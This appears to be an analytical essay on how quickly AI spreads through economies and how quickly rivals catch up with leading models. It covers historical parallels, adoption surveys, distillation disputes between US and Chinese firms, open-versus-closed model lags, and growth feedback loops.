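Wei and Solingen ask whether wars set off diffusion. Some historical evidence suggests they do. The US Army's armouries developed much of interchangeable manufacturing because soldiers needed muskets they could repair with spare parts. John Wilkinson invented a machine for boring cannon, and it later bored accurate cylinders for Watt's steam engines. Military buyers could pay for methods that were still too expensive for makers of sewing machines or pumps.

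Ding's book partly addresses the role of war by comparing his theory with one in which foreign threats push countries to modernise. But a threat that motivates a government is different from a war that damages its competitors. France fought for most of the years from 1792 to 1815, with its ports under blockade for long periods, while Britain had no foreign army on its soil. Some of Britain's lead in 1815 must have come from its rivals' losses rather than from how it trained its mechanics.

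### Britain's share of world output

Britain is also the best example of a country that gained for a long time from industrializing first. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing.

| Year | Britain's share | United States' share |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1800 | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 7.2% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% |
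| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% |

Britain's share of world manufacturing grew twelvefold in 130 years, although it had only about 2 percent of the world's people. The early figures are rough. Its share of all output, including farming and services, rose less, from about 5 percent in 1820 to 9 percent in 1870 by Angus Maddison's estimates.

Leading-sector theory explains part of this rise well. Cotton goods made up about half of British exports by 1830, and cheap machine-made cloth drove many hand spinners and weavers in other countries out of business. Ding's theory better explains what came next, when mechanisation spread to other industries and Britain's share doubled again. *British Economic Growth and Development* offers a different explanation for Britain's success, that its economy rarely shrank. A country that avoids slumps can pull ahead even if it grows no faster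 than others in good years.

Britain tried to keep its lead by banning skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States anyway in 1789 and was soon running a mill in Rhode Island. American manufacturing still took about another century to overtake Britain's, partly because the United States first had to populate a continent and build railways across it. A rival that already has the people, factories and engineers could catch up much sooner.

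### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Ding's theory isn't meant for such cases, in which a weapon can change a war without changing industry. In work with Allan Dafoe, which he summarises in *Research*, he treats nuclear weapons as a relatively narrow technology. He contrasts them with electricity and AI, whose military effects he expects to be broad and slow to arrive.

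Building the atomic bomb first helped the United States immediately. It dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days. The American monopoly brought much less over the next few years. The Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States moved bombers to Britain during the blockade, but it supplied West Berlin by air instead of using them.

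American intelligence had thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, helped Soviet scientists copy the American design. The scientists also knew that a bomb was possible, so they did not have to wonder whether to try.

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The American government never tried this, and the monopoly gave it less power to do so than one might expect. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and its planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of western Europe if war came. The Soviet Union had its own bombs by the time the United States had several hundred.

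## How fast AI is being put to use

A country could lose its lead in AI before gaining much from it, as the United States did with its monopoly on nuclear weapons, if companies, hospitals and governments need decades to put the technology to work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it will take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy by the same slow route as earlier technologies, including ones as important as electricity and the internet.

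### From the laboratory to the workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods (such as language models) from applications (such as a code editor built around a language model) and from adoption, and argue that each moves at its own speed. In a World Bank talk, Narayanan divides adoption into two stages. Individuals first learn to use a tool, and then, in a stage he calls adaptation, organisations, laws and habits change around it. Progress in methods can be a poor guide to progress in applications and adoption. For example, AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work doesn't consist of answering bar exam questions.

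Safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes could cause serious harm. Prospect magazine describes two of the pair's examples. Hospitals tried AI systems for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the systems often failed with real patients. Self-driving cars took far longer than people expected because driving involves so many rare situations, such as a box falling off the lorry in front. Developers need cars on the road to learn about these situations, but they can't safely put many cars on the road until the cars can handle them, so slow adoption also slows improvement. Narayanan expects the same of AI generally, because he thinks models have learned most of what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing.

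Organisations are slow to change even without such dangers, just as factory owners were slow to replace their line shafts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

The *Guide* also distinguishes between having access to a tool and using it for important work. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

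They expect AI's effects to be slow even if models keep improving quickly. When interest in their essay surged after many people found GPT-5 disappointing in August 2025, they said these new readers had misunderstood it. Neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their forecast, so the main test of it is data on adoption.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk in July, still expected adaptation to AI to take decades and judged that it had hardly begun. He put more weight on reliability than before. If an AI agent with a 70 percent success rate always succeeds at the same 70 tasks out of 100, a firm can hand those tasks over. If it fails unpredictably three times in ten at any task, someone has to check everything. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy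 had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five to ten percentage points.

Narayanan lists reliability among the barriers that companies won't remove in the laboratory. That seems wrong, or at least too strong, because developers can train and test for reliability, as they do for accuracy, and Narayanan himself hopes it will keep improving. Regulation and the need to reorganise firms are better examples of barriers that a new model can't remove.

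### What could make AI spread faster

AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. Anthropic's September 2025 report on the use of its models, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Uneven geographic and enterprise AI adoption*, notes that anyone can use AI by typing or speaking, without special training. Electricity, by contrast, took more than 30 years to reach farm households. Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in making this point, but the difference is real.

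Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it has made diffusion *feel* much faster. In the 1990s, a family might wait years for computers to get cheaper and meanwhile learn to use the internet at work or at a friend's house. Now a new AI feature appears on everyone's phone on the same day, and each person has to decide at once whether to use it.

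Their own example of thinking models suggests that the effect could be larger than "slightly". Use of these models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think. Adoption had been slow partly because people had to select a thinking model from a menu that few of them opened, and this one product change removed that obstacle.

AI can also help install itself, but Narayanan doubts this will be enough. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that the firm can take responsibility for, and estimates that writing the code was only about a third of the work. If so, an AI that wrote code ten times faster would cut the total time by 30 percent, and one that wrote it instantly by 33 percent.

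This assumes that AI won't learn to do the other two-thirds. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why it shouldn't learn that work, including managing other AIs. A company can pay people to record themselves doing a task and then train a model on the recordings. This would also get around Narayanan's point about learning by doing, at least for tasks where a recording captures what matters. It would work less well for rare emergencies, which few people could record.

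A third reply is that AI might have a large effect through a few sectors before it spreads widely. Programmers adopted AI exceptionally quickly, and their work includes building AI. If AI sped up AI research, a company could pull far ahead before most hospitals had reorganised their work to use it. An intelligence agency that used AI to find flaws in a rival's software also wouldn't need to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

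Narayanan answers that even an AI that could build its own successor would face limits outside the laboratory. Testing a new medicine, for example, can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. He therefore rejects the idea of a race to AGI in which the first country to reach some milestone gets the economic rewards. In his view, today's models already have most of that economic potential, but people still have to do the work of using them. His argument is persuasive for medicine and productivity, but less so for espionage, where a few hundred people could act on the results. The *Guide* concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

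By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were setting up a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They still think the pace depends on how quickly people and organisations change, but they also want to know whether processes such as drug trials could be made faster. The forecast that AI's effects will take decades therefore applies to institutions as they are now, and governments could shorten that time.

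### Counting users

Survey estimates of AI use in the United States range from 13 to 62 percent, mostly because the surveys count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study, uses a Census Bureau survey of firms. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) covers workers, as do the figures Allen (2026) compiled for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* also counts use at home.

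| Who counts as a user | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI at work or at home | 62% | May 2026 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Workers who have used AI for any of 11 job tasks | 55% | March 2026 | Census Bureau |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | about 38% | March 2026 | Census Bureau |
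| Firms that use AI, counted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 – January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Firms that use AI, each counted once | 18% | November 2025 – January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who used AI for work every day in the past week | about 13% | March 2026 | Census Bureau |

In March 2026, 55 percent of workers had used AI at work. Of those, 70 percent had used it in the past week and 24 percent had used it every day. The weekly and daily figures for that month combine these percentages.

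Estimates of AI use depend most on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Gallup surveyed more than 22,000 employed adults in late 2025. Almost half used AI at work at least a few times a year, nearly a quarter several times a week and 12 percent every day, according to TechSpot's *Use of AI in the workplace triples in two years*. Survey results differ much less when the question is about a definite habit, such as daily use, and Gallup's daily figure is very close to the Census Bureau's.

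Counting firms gives lower figures for AI use than counting workers because most firms are small. For example, a town might have a hospital that employs 900 people and nine shops that employ 100 between them. If only the hospital uses AI, 10 percent of the town's employers use it, but 90 percent of its workers have an employer that does. If a third of the hospital's staff use AI themselves, 30 percent of the town's workers use it.

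Managers and employees may also give different answers about the same firm, because an employee can use a chatbot without the firm having adopted AI, and a firm can run AI in its warehouse that most of the staff never see. People tend not to count AI built into other software, such as autocomplete.

Figures for the share of US firms using AI aren't comparable before and after November 2025 because the Census Bureau changed its survey question. It used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions", according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the old wording, the share grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, according to Allen. Under the new wording, it stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December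 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. But 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, finance and professional services had adopted it, so an average across all firms understates how common AI already is in some groups.

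### The personal computer and the internet at the same age

By August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. The Harvard Gazette (2024) puts adoption at 20 percent for the internet after two years and for the personal computer after three. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached close to 53 percent of the population within three years, also faster than the internet or the personal computer.

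The difference is smaller at work. According to The Decoder, 28 percent of employees in the same August 2024 survey used generative AI for their jobs, while personal computers had taken three years to reach 25 percent. The website adds that computers and the internet cost more and needed more equipment. IBM's first personal computer cost more than $1,500 in 1981, while anyone with a phone can try ChatGPT for free.

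Narayanan and Kapoor are particularly critical of a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* uses the same comparison as a clear example of fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor object that Instagram was not very useful until a person's friends had joined, that Netflix charged a subscription, and that use in the first two months reflects curiosity. They add that a year later ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users to 200 million. This was a fair criticism in 2025, but by November 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, far too many to explain by curiosity.

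Still, people can take up a technology quickly long before it makes them much more productive, as offices did with personal computers.

### Time saved and work produced

People use AI for a much smaller share of their time than the number of users might suggest. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimate that it assisted with 1 to 7 percent of American working hours in late 2024 and saved 1.4 percent of them. Narayanan used a range of 0.5 to 3.5 percent of hours in his World Bank talk and concluded that AI had raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, assuming that it saves a quarter of the time it is used for.

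In the Census Bureau's March 2026 survey, 25 percent of workers who had used AI in the past week thought it had saved them less than an hour, 31 percent one to two hours, 15 percent three to four, and 15 percent more than four. Ten percent thought it had saved them no time, and 3 percent thought it had lost them time. If we take the midpoint of each range and assume six hours for the top group, the average user saved roughly two hours. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use AI, that is about 2 percent of working time.

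If all of that time went into additional work, AI would have raised output per hour by about 0.6 percent a year since ChatGPT's release. That is close to the 0.68 percentage points a year that computing added between 1974 and 1990, when Robert Solow observed that the effect of computers didn't show up in the productivity statistics. AI could therefore already be raising productivity about as much as computers did then, and the effect would still be hard to see in the data.

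AI may save less time than surveys suggest, because people are poor judges of how much time it saves them. The research group METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is a good reason to distrust such surveys.

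Saved time doesn't always become additional work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official pay records. Users reported that chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their time, but the chatbots had no measurable effect on their pay or hours up to 2024.

In May 2026, Thompson observed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American economic growth was average and unemployment was under 5 percent three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Stanford HAI finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks. It also estimates that AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they pay for it, a benefit that productivity statistics mostly leave out.

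Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, report that New York State asks companies to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But companies may prefer not to tick the box, and Narayanan and Kapoor also cite research that AI affects jobs by slowing hiring rather than through layoffs. Stanford HAI sees signs that the effect is falling mostly on the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI, and a layoff count would miss those who were never hired.

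### The United States and China

China's official internet agency, CNNIC, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. That was more than twice as many as six months earlier. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. Because the Chinese figure also includes children and people over 64, the gap between working-age adults in the two countries was probably smaller than the difference between the two percentages.

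China has more factory machines that AI could control than the United States does. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Many industrial robots only repeat a programmed movement, so the number of robots does not show how widely factories use AI. Adding AI may still be easier in a factory that already runs on robots and sensors than in one that runs on paper forms.

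China may be ahead in using AI in heavy industry, and the United States in using it in offices. If so, the United States would gain more at first, because current models are best at writing, coding and analysing documents. China would gain more if AI became equally good at controlling machines. The Chinese government has also set adoption targets, which may speed up real use but give firms a reason to report use that barely exists.

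### Signs of decades and signs of years

A few measures could help tell the two forecasts apart. The thresholds below are rough.

| Measure | Would favour decades | Would favour years | Latest American figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use at work | Remains a minority habit | Passes half of workers by about 2030 | About 13% |
| Use within firms | Stays in a few functions | Spreads to most functions | 57% of users have three or fewer |
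| Working time saved | Levels off at a few percent | Reaches 10% or more | About 2% |
| Reliability of AI agents | Keeps lagging behind accuracy | Catches up | Up 5 to 10 points in two years |
| Economic growth | Stays near its usual rate | Speeds up across most industries | Average |

For now, all five fit the forecast of decades better than the forecast of years, although the number of people who have tried AI has grown at a pace closer to the latter. The first two deserve the most attention because daily use and the spread of AI within firms should change early if AI is going to transform work quickly. Growth could stay ordinary for some time under either forecast because of the productivity J-curve.

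Adoption should jump after a strong release if firms are waiting for better models, but climb steadily regardless of releases if the work of reorganising is holding them back. The share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026, even though Anthropic released Claude 4.6 during that time. That favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view, although a yes-or-no question wouldn't show whether firms that already used AI began using it far more.

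If that share kept growing by three percentage points every five months, half of American firms would use AI by about 2030. Electric motors took ten years to go from 25 to 53 percent of factory power. But a firm counts as an AI user even if its only AI is a chatbot in the marketing department, while the figures for electric motors measured how much of the power they supplied.

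## How quickly rivals catch up with the leading AI models

AI companies have caught up with one another much faster than most firms have put AI to use. Most estimates put open-weight models two to eight months behind the best closed ones. Developers of open-weight models learn from the leaders in several ways, each of which gives them only part of what they need.

### Papers, products and people

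Competitors can learn an idea from a published paper, as they did from Google's paper on the transformer. But papers usually leave out the training data, the failed experiments and the small adjustments that keep a large training run from going wrong, and competitors still have to obtain the chips. Companies can also stop publishing. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size, data and training method secret, and gave competition as one of its reasons.

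A new product shows rivals what is possible even if its maker doesn't explain how it works, just as the bombing of Hiroshima showed Soviet physicists that an atomic bomb could be built. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Other companies then knew the approach was worth funding, but had to work out for themselves how to train such a model. DeepSeek released its own, R1, 130 days later. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the best closed models had reached R1's score 130 days before R1 did, which suggests that R1 had matched o1-preview.

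*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which a leading company makes an advance and its rivals then work out what it did. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and finds that in each new era, open models took half as long to match that era's first closed model as they had in the previous era. Three eras are too few to establish a trend towards faster catch-up, but the cycle itself is easy to recognise.

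Employees who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and how to tell early that a training run is in trouble. They can't legally take the code, the data or the model. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Moves between leading American and Chinese companies are probably rarer, but China has plenty of researchers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites a sample of authors at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in which 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States.

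### Open weights

An open-weight release gives rivals a finished model that they can run, study and train further on the day it comes out, but not the method used to train it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A company that downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3 can therefore use the model, but still has to work out how to build a better one.

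### Distillation

Distillation lets a company learn from a closed model that it can only query. The company sends the stronger model many prompts, such as programming problems, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors doing it to Claude without permission.

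Rivals that copy a leading model gain the most from the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic trained models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. This is why companies now hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

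Distillation doesn't give the copier the original model's weights or the methods that produced them. The copier also needs a capable model to start with, and it learns most about the subjects it asks about. A company that relied on distillation alone would always be behind, because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was attributing more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone, according to EconoTimes. In a joint advisory that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale and called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI.

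China's commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere, including in the US, use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times.

Large-scale copying seems likely, but there is much weaker evidence that it is the core of Chinese AI development. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a model gained from them. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, to teach several smaller models to reason, while millions of repetitive exchanges might add little. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), which urges the United States to protect its lead, accepts that benchmark results alone can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.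 The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025.

Leading companies can make distillation harder. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new defences cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent. The defences restrict access to Claude's reasoning, detect attempts to extract it and make repeated attempts expensive. They also cost Anthropic revenue, since distillers are paying customers. 许 reports the company's warning that distillers may move to models with weaker protection. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a company can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is much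 harder to stop than direct copying.

### Falling costs

Even a rival that learned nothing from the leader would benefit from falling costs. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise research by Epoch AI on the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They estimate that the cost falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

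The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge more for it, until competitors arrive.

These figures are for running a model, not training one, and some of the fall may come from companies selling at a loss to win customers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate, of 5 to 10 times a year. Either rate soon makes last year's best performance affordable to almost anyone, but not this year's. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that leading companies' models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of ability, and thinks this makes open models less of a threat to those companies than they appear.

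### How far behind the followers are

For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a general index of ability to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until a better open model appears.

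Using its own index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the leading models on average since January, up from its estimate of three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags in particular skills. Mozilla's estimate, which Tom's Hardware reports, is based on the length of task that models can complete. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives a British government estimate for cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, reported the longest lag after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields.

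| Source | What it compares with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Open-weight models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Best open-weight models, cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general ability | 177 days |
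| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |

Most of these estimates compare open models with closed ones. This is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States, because Ergo is American and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

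The leading American companies are much closer to one another. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index. A country can therefore lead another by several months even when none of its companies clearly leads the others.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI estimated eight months using a different set of tests, fixed in advance and partly non-public. A model can score higher on a public test because its developer deliberately prepared it for that test or because the questions leaked into its training data.

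Many older tests have also become too easy to separate strong models. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in its evaluation:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
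| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Cyber challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

CAISI combines such results using a method from school testing. The method assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 13 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

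CAISI gave each of its five fields equal weight. Two of them, cyber skills and abstract reasoning, had only one test each, and V4 Pro did badly on both. Someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could reasonably estimate a much shorter lag.

The ranking of models can even reverse depending on the task. In July 2026, Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which produces the parts of a website that users see, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The same month, British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It also reports that Kimi K3 never gained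 the ability to run its own code on a target in 41 attempts to exploit browser software, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

Small errors in a model's score can change its estimated lag by months. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, a score of about 152, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. A score of 150 would match GPT-5, which was eight months old at the time, while a score of 155 would match Claude Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old. Some of the disagreement between estimates of three months and eight months is probably due to such errors.

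All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. The true gap between leaders and followers may therefore be longer than the public one, though followers also have unreleased models.

### The age of the matched model and the time left to catch up

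A three-month lag means that a follower has matched a model that is three months old, not that it will match today's best model in three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 51 on a general index. A closed model had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but by the time GLM-5.2 matched it, the best closed model had a score of 60.

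GLM's developer would need three months to reach 60 if it improved by three points a month, and nine months if it improved by one. By then the leader would probably have improved too. The lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, but a government estimating how long its lead will last needs to know how fast the follower is improving.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in time stays the same. Suppose the length of programming task that the best model can complete doubles every six months for a year, and then every two months because AI has sped up research. A follower that stays six months behind can at first complete tasks half as long as the leader's, but six months after the speedup it can complete tasks only one-eighth as long.

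| Month | Leader can complete tasks of | Follower can complete tasks of | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 4 hours | One half |
| 6 | 16 hours | 8 hours | One half |
| 12 | 32 hours | 16 hours | One half |
| 18 | 256 hours | 32 hours | One eighth |

The lag alone would not show the change between months 12 and 18. Epoch AI's index shows no such jump so far. The average gap between open and closed models was about seven points in October 2025 and eight in early 2026. SCSP reads Epoch AI's chart as showing a gap between the United States and China of about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. It later compares Fable 5 at 163 with Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of five. The gap has both narrowed and widened, which is consistent with followers catching up in bursts.

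### What could change the lag

A shortage of chips is the strongest reason to expect China to fall further behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls. But it also reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage as one of their main constraints. Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months.

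Secrecy could lengthen the lag too. If American companies publish less and hide more of their models' reasoning, rivals will have to repeat more of the research. Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories are beginning to keep their best models closed. That would make open-weight models look further behind even if China's best models were as close as before.

The number of Chinese competitors, however, raises the chance that one of them will catch up. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, including the smartphone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. If ten companies each had an independent 20 percent chance of matching the leader within six months, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 89 percent. In practice their chances are linked because they all face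 the same chip shortage, and dividing the supply among dozens of companies leaves each with fewer chips. Still, China could catch up even if most of them failed. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, which suggests that the shortage slows developers without stopping them.

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders despite several years of chip controls, so a lag of years seems unlikely unless progress speeds up sharply or several of these barriers tighten at once. The defences against distillation that Anthropic announced in October 2026 offer a test of whether distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. If it is, the models that Chinese companies train in 2027 should fall noticeably further behind. A worsening chip shortage could have the same effect, but it would slow every Chinese developer, while better defences should mainly slow those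 that relied on distillation.

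## Feedback loops that could make a lead in AI permanent

American companies are only months ahead of Chinese ones, but even a short lead could become permanent if being ahead made a country grow faster. Tom Davidson makes a simple version of this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In recent history countries have grown at fairly steady rates, so a country with twice another's output tends to keep about twice as much. Once AGI and robots could do any job, a country could spend its output on more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

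His illustration uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years and k sets how strongly output raises growth. If k is 0.1 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the larger initially grows at 20 percent a year and the smaller at 10 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
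| 1 | 2.50 | 1.11 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 1.43 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 1.67 | 6.00 |

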